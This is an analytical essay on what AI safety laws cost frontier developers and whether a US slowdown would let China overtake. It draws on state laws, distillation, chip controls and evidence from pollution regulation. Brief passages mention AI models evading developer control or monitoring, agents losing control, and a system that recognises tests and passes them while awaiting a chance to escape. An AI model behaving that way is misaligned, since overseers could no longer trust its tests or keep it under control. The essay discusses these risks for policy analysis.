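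The players' choices are better evidence, because nobody made them deploy. Players who worried about AI safety still refused to wait. But teams often finished their most advanced AI on the last turn, when waiting would have meant ending the game without finding out what it did.

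## What would AI safety standards cost a developer?

The modeller chooses the value of the "safety tax" in Jensen's model. For a real developer, the tax would consist of money, staff time and delay, and writing a report requires far less of these than proving that an AGI is safe.

### Disclosure

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.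 The causes listed in the law include a model evading its developer's control.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most types of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Employees who work on these risks must have an anonymous way to raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

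SB 53 lets each company decide what to put in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this "a very light-touch approach". But a company must follow whatever framework it publishes, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's. The main difference for a developer in an emergency is the deadline, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets at 72 hours. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July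 2026 using the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that complies with one of these laws has therefore done much of the work for the other two.

As a rough estimate, suppose a company needs 20 people for this work and each costs $500,000 a year. The total would be $10 million a year, or about 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. For a company that spends $25 billion training a single model, it would be 0.04% of the training cost.

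The extra cost is probably lower still, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them to. Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests it expected compliance to cost it little, though it may also have wanted competitors to bear costs it had already accepted. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. Disclosure could help competitors, but all three laws let companies redact trade secrets.

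### Testing and audits

The Center for AI Policy, which argued for mandatory testing, estimated that evaluating the most powerful models before release would cost less than 0.5% of what developers spend on training them. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, its analyst Wilson (2024) wrote that evaluators might pose as malicious users, measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, or run automated tests. Wilson put the cost of a high-quality set of evaluations at about $235,000, which was 0.3% of the estimated $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.12% of the $191 million for Google's Gemini.

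These figures cover only the tests. If a test finds a serious problem, the developer also has to fix it, which could cost far more than finding it. The law imposes this extra cost mainly on companies that would otherwise have released the model without fixing it.

Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A first violation of the law can cost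 up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to conclude that any model is safe. The audit will take up staff time, but it should rarely delay a release because the company doesn't need the auditor's permission to release a model.

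### How much of the American lead would this use up?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much of its lead America would lose because of the cost of such rules. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he guessed that their annual budgets were $5 million and $15 million. Because companies pay higher salaries, he estimated $25 million for the testing. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

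People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested multiplying his figure by ten, to 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, outside audits and technology to verify where chips are. He estimated that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys 10/1.02, or about 9.8 times as much as China has.

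Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years of lead. We can use that to express other costs as time, assuming that each further doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months:

| Effect of the rules | Advantage left, starting from 10 | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs 2% more | 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Training costs 25% more | 8 | 5–10 weeks |
| Training costs twice as much | 5 | 4–7 months |
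| All work stops for one month | equivalent to 8.3–9.1 | 1 month |
| All work stops for six months | equivalent to 3.2–5.6 | 6 months |

The 25% row is there because the result depends heavily on what training costs. Wilson cited a forecast that the cost of a training run would reach $1 billion by 2027, a small fraction of Alexander's figure for GPT-6. At that price, $25 million of testing would be 2.5% of the training cost, and the tenfold allowance for complexity and delay would make it 25%. But Wilson's $235,000 for testing is about a hundredth of Alexander's testing budget, partly because it pays for one set of tests, while Alexander's budget pays for a year of work.

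The size of the American advantage is also uncertain. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed large chip sales to China. A 2% cost would reduce those ratios to about 30.4, 9.8 and 1.67.

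In each case, the extra cost shortens the lead by the same three to six days. But a ratio of 1.7 gives a lead of only about three to six months, so a one-month stoppage would use up between a sixth and a third of it. Delay therefore matters much more than money, especially if the lead is small.

Alexander limits his estimate to rules about catastrophic risks. He thinks laws such as the Colorado AI Act of 2024 could do more harm to American competitiveness, because that law makes schools, hospitals and businesses check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. The expense falls on many small organizations instead of a few very rich ones, and some of the small ones may decide not to use AI.

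### Does compliance slow everything down?

The economics blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but thinks the direct cost is the wrong thing to measure. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), he argues that a company can't keep compliance separate from its other work. Engineers have to wait for approvals and attend meetings, and the whole company tries new ideas more slowly. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He says they slow the business by far more than 2.5%.

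Alexander's 1% already allows for complexity and delay, so Krishnan can't simply add friction on top of it. He needs to show that the allowance is too small, or that friction does a different kind of damage. The second possibility is more worrying, because a company that works 10% more slowly falls another five weeks behind every year, while one that pays 2% more for each training run stays a few days behind where it would have been.

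The Facebook example doesn't show how large the slowdown would be. Krishnan doesn't measure the strain Facebook's lawyers cause, and they presumably work on many things besides safety, such as advertising, privacy and competition law. He also accepts that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth the slowdown, since Facebook chose to hire them.

The evidence on release dates suggests that the state laws cause little delay. SB 53 lets a company publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model and sets no waiting period. Companies have voluntarily accepted longer delays, including the months-long ones in 2023 that Brundage described. A law that required such delays again would set a company back somewhat in a close race, but companies have worked that way before.

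A delay before public release also doesn't stop some of the most important work. Staff can keep using the new model for AI research while outsiders test it, and Wilson points out that the military can get access before the public does. If the race is mainly about using AI to improve AI, testing before public release would hurt the developer's sales more than its progress. A rule requiring tests before internal use would set the developer back much more, because it would also delay that research.

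METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic gives some idea of how disruptive outside scrutiny is. The acceleration METR found suggests that the investigation did not halt Anthropic's work, though nobody knows whether the company would have moved faster without it. Anthropic had agreed to the investigation and could redact the results, so a company facing a hostile inspector might have a harder time.

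Krishnan also worries about hiring. AI companies compete for brilliant 22-year-olds, and he doubts they want to work somewhere with more compliance. One reader replied that the strong researchers he knew wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Neither claim is based on systematic evidence.

Krishnan's third argument is that regulation tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks. The state laws give him some support. California's legislators dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, but Illinois then required them from 2028. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days in California to 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York's act also authorizes further rules.

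However, state politicians have also blocked or weakened bills. California's governor vetoed a stricter predecessor to SB 53 in 2024. As SB 53 went through the legislature, its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. New York replaced much of its original act with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. So far, lobbying has limited the growth of these rules, though a disaster could change that quickly.

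Krishnan thinks that whether safety rules would make the United States lose the race depends on five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves itself, how hard alignment is and how soon China could catch up. If AI improves itself and the race is close, every month matters and a real slowdown would be disastrous. If the United States keeps a tenfold advantage in computing power, the rules would set it back very little. He also says that much safety work is ordinary engineering that companies need to do anyway to make a good product, which supports Alexander's view.

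### Could rules help a developer?

Some safety rules may protect a lead as well as cost money. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they prevent theft of unreleased models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Alexander argues that protecting them makes it harder for a hostile AI to escape and for Chinese spies to break in. Using better security to prevent a single theft that would have saved a rival one month would more than make up for the three to six days lost to a 2% cost.

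Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress. The law also sets no minimum level of security, so a company with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately and following its own description. And it does nothing about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, says that stopping distillation and evasion of chip export controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Protecting weights would not stop distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers.

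Safety rules could also save developers from expensive accidents. OpenAI's search for unintended activity by its agents costs as much as Alexander's $25 million testing budget every 50 days. This supports his case only if tests would have prevented the incidents, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A rule on isolating test environments might have helped more than a requirement for more testing.

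Wilson makes the broader claim that tested products would win more customers. In 2024, only 39% of Americans said they would trust AI at work. People fly partly because they trust aircraft inspections, but a survey about trust can't show that a testing law would increase sales.

### What would proof of safety cost?

Tegmark's standard in *The Hopium Wars* is much more demanding, because the developer has to prove with numbers that a system is safe before releasing it. He models it on the rules for drugs, jet engines and reactors.

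This might be affordable for an ordinary AI tool. A developer would need about three million hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million hours, his figure for jet engines. Ten thousand copies of a program could do that in under two weeks. At a hypothetical $10 an hour per copy, the test would cost $30 million, close to Alexander's estimate for much lighter rules.

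Testing to the reactor standard of less than one failure in a million years would require about three million years without a failure. At the same price, that would cost roughly $260 billion, several times the highest figure for training GPT-6. Nuclear engineers calculate the risk instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that the United States developed such methods while competing with the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. A government in an arms race can therefore still demand risk figures, but the demand is useful only if somebody knows how to calculate them.

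Nobody knows how much testing would be enough to show that an AGI is safe. Hours of testing are good evidence only if the system behaves the same way outside the test, and a system that recognizes tests may not. Ten thousand copies of a system would also share the same flaws, so if it were waiting for a real opportunity to escape, every copy could pass every hour of the test. Researchers can count the failures in a drug trial, but a single escape by a superintelligence might kill everyone.

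Even a very low failure rate could be too high for a system that runs as many copies. If OpenAI had kept 10,000 agents running continuously for 11 months, the 80 losses of control that California alleges would amount to about one per million agent-hours, the same as the jet-engine rate. A regulator would therefore have to limit the total risk from all copies of a system, and that limit is harder to meet.

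Tegmark's rule would therefore work as a pause on AGI, and its burden on a developer depends on how long the pause lasts. He writes that it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" if necessary. That is at least ten times the one- to two-year lead that Alexander estimates, so the United States would lose its lead in AGI if it adopted the rule alone and China kept going. Supporters of Tegmark's standard can't use Alexander's 1–2% to show that its burden is small. Alexander doesn't use it that way, and he says that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may one day make the worry about China relevant.

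The cost to a company would depend on where regulators drew the line between AGI and the controllable tools that Tegmark wants to encourage. If the rule stopped only AGI, developers would keep their current products and could still earn a fortune by working out how to control AGI. If regulators decided that today's autonomous agents also lacked adequate proof of safety, developers would lose products they already sell.

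Most people who want a pause want it to bind every country. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Under such a treaty, American developers would lose revenue and leave expensive equipment idle, but they would keep their position relative to Chinese developers as long as both sides complied.

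## If the United States slowed down, would China take the lead?

A slowdown that applied only to American companies would let China overtake if it lasted long enough. How long that would take depends on the size of the American lead and on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, cites that figure in a late-2026 analysis of the effects of an American slowdown and says most other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, puts the gap at six and a half months. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

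Chinese state media report a much smaller gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which attributed the latest fall to a model DeepSeek released in September. But seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%.

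These percentages measure gaps in score, and the same lag in time can produce a small or large gap in score. Suppose the best American score on an old test rose only from 87 to 90 over the past seven months, because there was little left to get right. A Chinese model that now scores 87 is about 3% behind in score and seven months behind in time. On a harder test, where the best American score rose from 30 to 60 over the same period, a Chinese model with the same seven-month lag would score 30, half the American score.

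Both 3% and 28% could therefore fit Epoch's estimate. Turning a score gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score has been rising. Artificial Analysis's older scores are a poor guide to that, because it has changed how it calculates its index.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, disagrees with Epoch about how many months China is behind. He told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. Epoch's estimate comes from comparing many models' test results and release dates, so it probably deserves more weight than one expert's judgement.

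The gap also varies by skill. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) said its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws in software, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that nobody had independently verified the result and that the test is only one measure of hacking ability. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* judged in April that the American advantage in coding agents was large and not closing. Months later, ChinaTalk thought coding agents were the area where China was closest. If both were right at the time, China quickly narrowed the gap in the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

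The American lead may be longer than public tests show. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months. Some people in the Chinese industry also suspect a longer lead, including a speaker in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* who thought American companies probably had stronger systems they had not released.

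### How China keeps up

Fast following means staying close behind a leader by using its published ideas, model outputs, chips or secrets. ChinaTalk compares it to cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and can keep pace with less effort.

The best-documented way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, which means training its own model on the leading model's answers. This lets the follower avoid much of the expense of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small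 model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called that accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture.

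The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have started to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills, because customers have to see the code and can test whether it works.

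A follower also gains by waiting. American researchers describe promising techniques in blog posts and at parties, so Chinese companies can skip the experiments that failed. Suppliers that charge American companies a premium for new training data and practice environments often sell the same material for much less a few months later.

Theft is harder to measure because spies can take research secrets or a model's weights without the theft ever becoming public. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that theft helps China by improving its own industry and by undermining American companies' markets and influence.

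Finally, China uses American chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, partly because Washington and the Dutch government have kept the best chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get them in three ways:

- **Buying.** Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, but Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules.
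- **Smuggling.** One group peeled the Nvidia labels off chips and put on those of an invented brand. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power.
- **Renting.** The export rules long allowed Chinese companies to use chips abroad that they could not import. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to fly home with it. The Institute for Progress puts rented computing power at nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to a later article in Hindustan Times.

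### What is fast following worth?

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. It finds that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with more computing power, that advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

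A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months. By that measure, distillation helps China as much as quadrupling its computing power would.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast following. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates draw on overlapping and rather scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's small-model experiment, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The institute's calculation also attributes almost none of the benefit of following to theft, cheap data or published methods. ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months.

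### How long could the United States slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

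But he also says, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Epoch's figure would allow a slowdown of about seven months, or nine with ChinaTalk's correction, well short of the year or two he wants.

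Amodei therefore wants a longer lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He thinks these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. Chinese critics quickly pointed out that they would also hurt his company's competitors. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law that would include pacing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

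Amodei's limit assumes that China keeps going at the same speed while the United States slows. If Chinese companies depend on American progress, they slow down too.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and loses six months of progress, either because its companies stop for six months or because they work at half speed for a year. Let f be the share of China's progress that depends on America's. China then loses 6f months as well, and the new gap is

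7 − 6(1 − f)

If none of China's progress depends on America's (f = 0), China's pace does not change and the gap shrinks to one month. If half of it does, China loses three months and the gap is four months. If all of it does, China loses six months and stays seven months behind.

ChinaTalk's numbers are close to the middle case if fast following always closes about half the gap between what China could do alone and what the United States has done. The United States could then stop for 14 months before China caught up, twice as long as Amodei's principle seems to allow. But fast following might instead move China forward by a fixed six or seven months, however large the gap is. China would then almost catch up after a six-month stop, although copying alone could not take it past the model it was copying.

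Both versions probably overstate the United States' advantage. A Chinese company can distil an American model and then improve the copy with its own reinforcement learning, so the copy could match the original and then surpass it. The Chinese government might also spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead.

### Limiting compute or automated research

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown that it considers politically possible and potentially effective. The first limits what companies use to build AI, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so American companies that gave up a large share of their computing power would lose less ground than one might expect.

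The institute's figure of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough idea of what the United States would lose by slowing down. The table assumes China's computing power stays the same.

| Computing power American companies give up | American advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation closes half the gap | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
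| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | none |

American companies could give up half their computing power and stay ahead on either assumption. If they gave up three-quarters, whether they stayed ahead would depend on how distillation works, which nobody understands well enough to rely on.

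A cap on automated research is riskier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. If American companies gave up that help and Chinese companies acquired it, China would make two months of progress for each American month, and a seven-month gap would close in seven months. China's chip shortage makes this less likely, because running many automated researchers and testing their ideas takes a lot of computing power. Chinese spies might still steal the method.

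### Delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies can keep building but must hold new models back for longer while they test them. The Trump administration has already done this on a small scale. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that officials delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks because they were worried about hackers.

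If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The seven-month example shows how, although the gap between the models that customers can use would shrink:

| China's dependence on released American models | Gap to the best American system | Gap to the best released American model |
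|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| None | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half | 10 months | 4 months |
| Complete | 13 months | 7 months |

In the middle case, China goes from seven months behind the best American system to ten months behind, while appearing to have caught up to within four months. Newspapers would report that China was closing in, and politicians might well call off the delay in response.

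The example assumes that China learns only from models the public can use. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, the benefit would disappear at once, so a rule on release dates also needs good security. The rule's safety benefit is also limited, because companies would still be running more powerful systems in their own data centres. ChinaTalk itself says that delaying releases is not pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before.

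ChinaTalk expects delays to reduce American companies' sales but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors, since some customers would keep using the older American model.

### The chip controls of November 2026

Washington has since tried to close the largest gap in its export rules. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; SI is Washington's new term for AI). On 30 November, Nvidia said it had begun using technology that tracks where its chips are.

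Chinese developers say they already feel the effects. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow and updates would be late. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign computing power. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027. The rule cannot fully explain that delay, because it took effect only in the second half of November and gave existing suppliers time to apply. American efforts against distillation may have contributed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those efforts hurt sooner because they affect the refinement of existing models, while a shortage of computing power affects the large training runs behind new ones.

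China's large technology companies can cope with US restrictions better than its start-ups can. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they have other income. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen says US chip rules and efforts against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The restrictions have hardly affected companies that build applications on existing models.

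The Institute for Progress's numbers suggest a smaller effect for China as a whole. If China lost all its rented computing power, nearly a quarter of its supply, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding about 1.3 months to the American lead. If China lost its smuggled chips too, the advantage would reach 29 times, and the total gain would be 2.8 months. Ahmed reports an estimate that China could fall up to nine months behind, which is consistent with these figures. Successful measures against distillation would extend the lead more than both chip measures together.

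How much of this happens will depend on enforcement. Middlemen may lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and many H200 chips are reportedly in Hong Kong, where Beijing could let them through to the mainland. But strict rules have worked before. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

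### Could China lead without following?

If a slowdown lasted several years, China's position would differ from the one in these estimates. UBS, a Swiss bank, thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But that share would rise even without more Chinese production if imports fell sharply. The chips also need fast memory, and only about a fifth of the Chinese manufacturer CXMT's output of one important type is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. American controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve that hardware, so the controls may eventually shorten the American lead even though they lengthen it now.

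Chinese researchers also develop new ideas themselves. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek has invented ways to run models more cheaply that other companies now study. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power should find more of these improvements because they can run more experiments, and that Chinese inventions also spread to America.

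Imitation might even be holding China back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude. If American companies stopped providing something to copy, other Chinese developers might also have to work without distillation. They would probably lose ground at first. We can't tell from their record so far whether they would later overtake American companies, because they have mostly followed them.

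China's clearest strength is in putting AI to use. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* presents Alexander's view that Beijing accepts its models will be a year or two behind and hopes to win by building them into robots, drones and weapons first. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that China leads in physical AI, while America leads in software and agents. Chinese models are also popular abroad because most are free to download. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

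If usefulness matters more than raw ability, the United States could keep the best models and still lose to China, but that is a weak argument against slowing the development of more powerful models. China has its factories whether or not American companies train a more powerful model next year, and a limit on new models would leave American businesses free to make better use of the ones they have. A rule that discouraged hospitals or manufacturers from adopting AI would give China a greater advantage in putting AI to use.

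A slowdown might also drive talent and money elsewhere. So far, researchers have mostly moved towards the United States. Qian cites a count of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power. Those figures come from years when American companies were going as fast as they could, and some researchers might leave if the law kept them from the most advanced work. According to Noahpinion, a greater danger is that the Trump administration will push Chinese researchers out of the country, which could happen without any safety rule.

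Investors would have few obvious alternatives in China, where the six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. An American company might instead try to train its models in a third country, but it probably couldn't easily escape American regulation that way. Under the November rule, Washington claims the power to decide who may rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and it could presumably use that power against American companies that moved abroad.

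## Did safety rules in other industries cost countries their lead?

Politicians warned that regulation would hand an industry to foreign competitors long before anyone proposed regulating AI. Economists have tested that warning most thoroughly for pollution rules, because countries adopted them at different times and some kept records of what their factories spent to comply.

### Pollution rules and the Porter hypothesis

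In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two main versions of the idea. The weak version is that well-designed rules prompt innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation often gains companies more than the rules cost them. Many economists doubt the strong version because a company shouldn't need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter answers that managers miss opportunities through habit or poor information.

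The opposing view, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that strict environmental rules raise costs and drive polluting industries to countries with lax ones. The argument that AI safety standards would let a rival country overtake relies on essentially the same reasoning.

Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, drew on more than a hundred studies and found little evidence that environmental rules had done American manufacturers much harm. Compliance made up only about 2% of industry's costs on average, the same percentage Alexander estimated AI safety rules would add to the cost of training. Other rich countries had fairly similar rules, and multinationals were reluctant to build substandard plants in poor ones. But only two of the studies took account of differences in delay and litigation, the kind of problem that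 worries Krishnan.

Two decades later, with far better data, Dechezleprêtre and Sato reached much the same conclusion in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017). Strict rules do some harm to trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mostly in a few heavily polluting industries. One of their own studies of 42 countries found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. The largest study of American factories found that productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in strictly regulated counties, with nearly all of the fall in the first year. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* puts the fall at 2.6% for polluting plants that stayed open.

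The effects are larger where moving is easy. In New York State, counties under strict air-quality rules attracted about 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. Moving to another country is harder, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that transport costs, closeness to customers and the quality of local workers usually matter more than environmental rules.

The weak version of Porter's hypothesis has held up well. Companies covered by the European Union's carbon market, for instance, increased their low-carbon innovation by 30% relative to similar companies outside it. There is much less evidence for the strong version. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, described by Ambec and colleagues (2013), found that strict rules led to innovation that helped business, but not enough to cover the cost of the rules.

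Newer research gives Porter slightly more support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, though positive effects were more likely for countries or regions than for single companies. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) found that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without significantly affecting companies' profits or employment. Regulated companies' revenues rose by 15%. But *What are the economic and environmental effects of the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (OECD, 2023) points out that permits cost only about €20 a tonne of carbon dioxide in those years and that governments gave many away.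 The price has since reached about €80, and the result may not hold at that price.

Other kinds of regulation can do more damage. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) estimates that French rules that apply only to companies above a certain size reduce the country's total innovation by 5.7%, partly because companies near the threshold avoid growing. It finds that the loss consists of small improvements, and that companies that still innovate tend to aim for breakthroughs.

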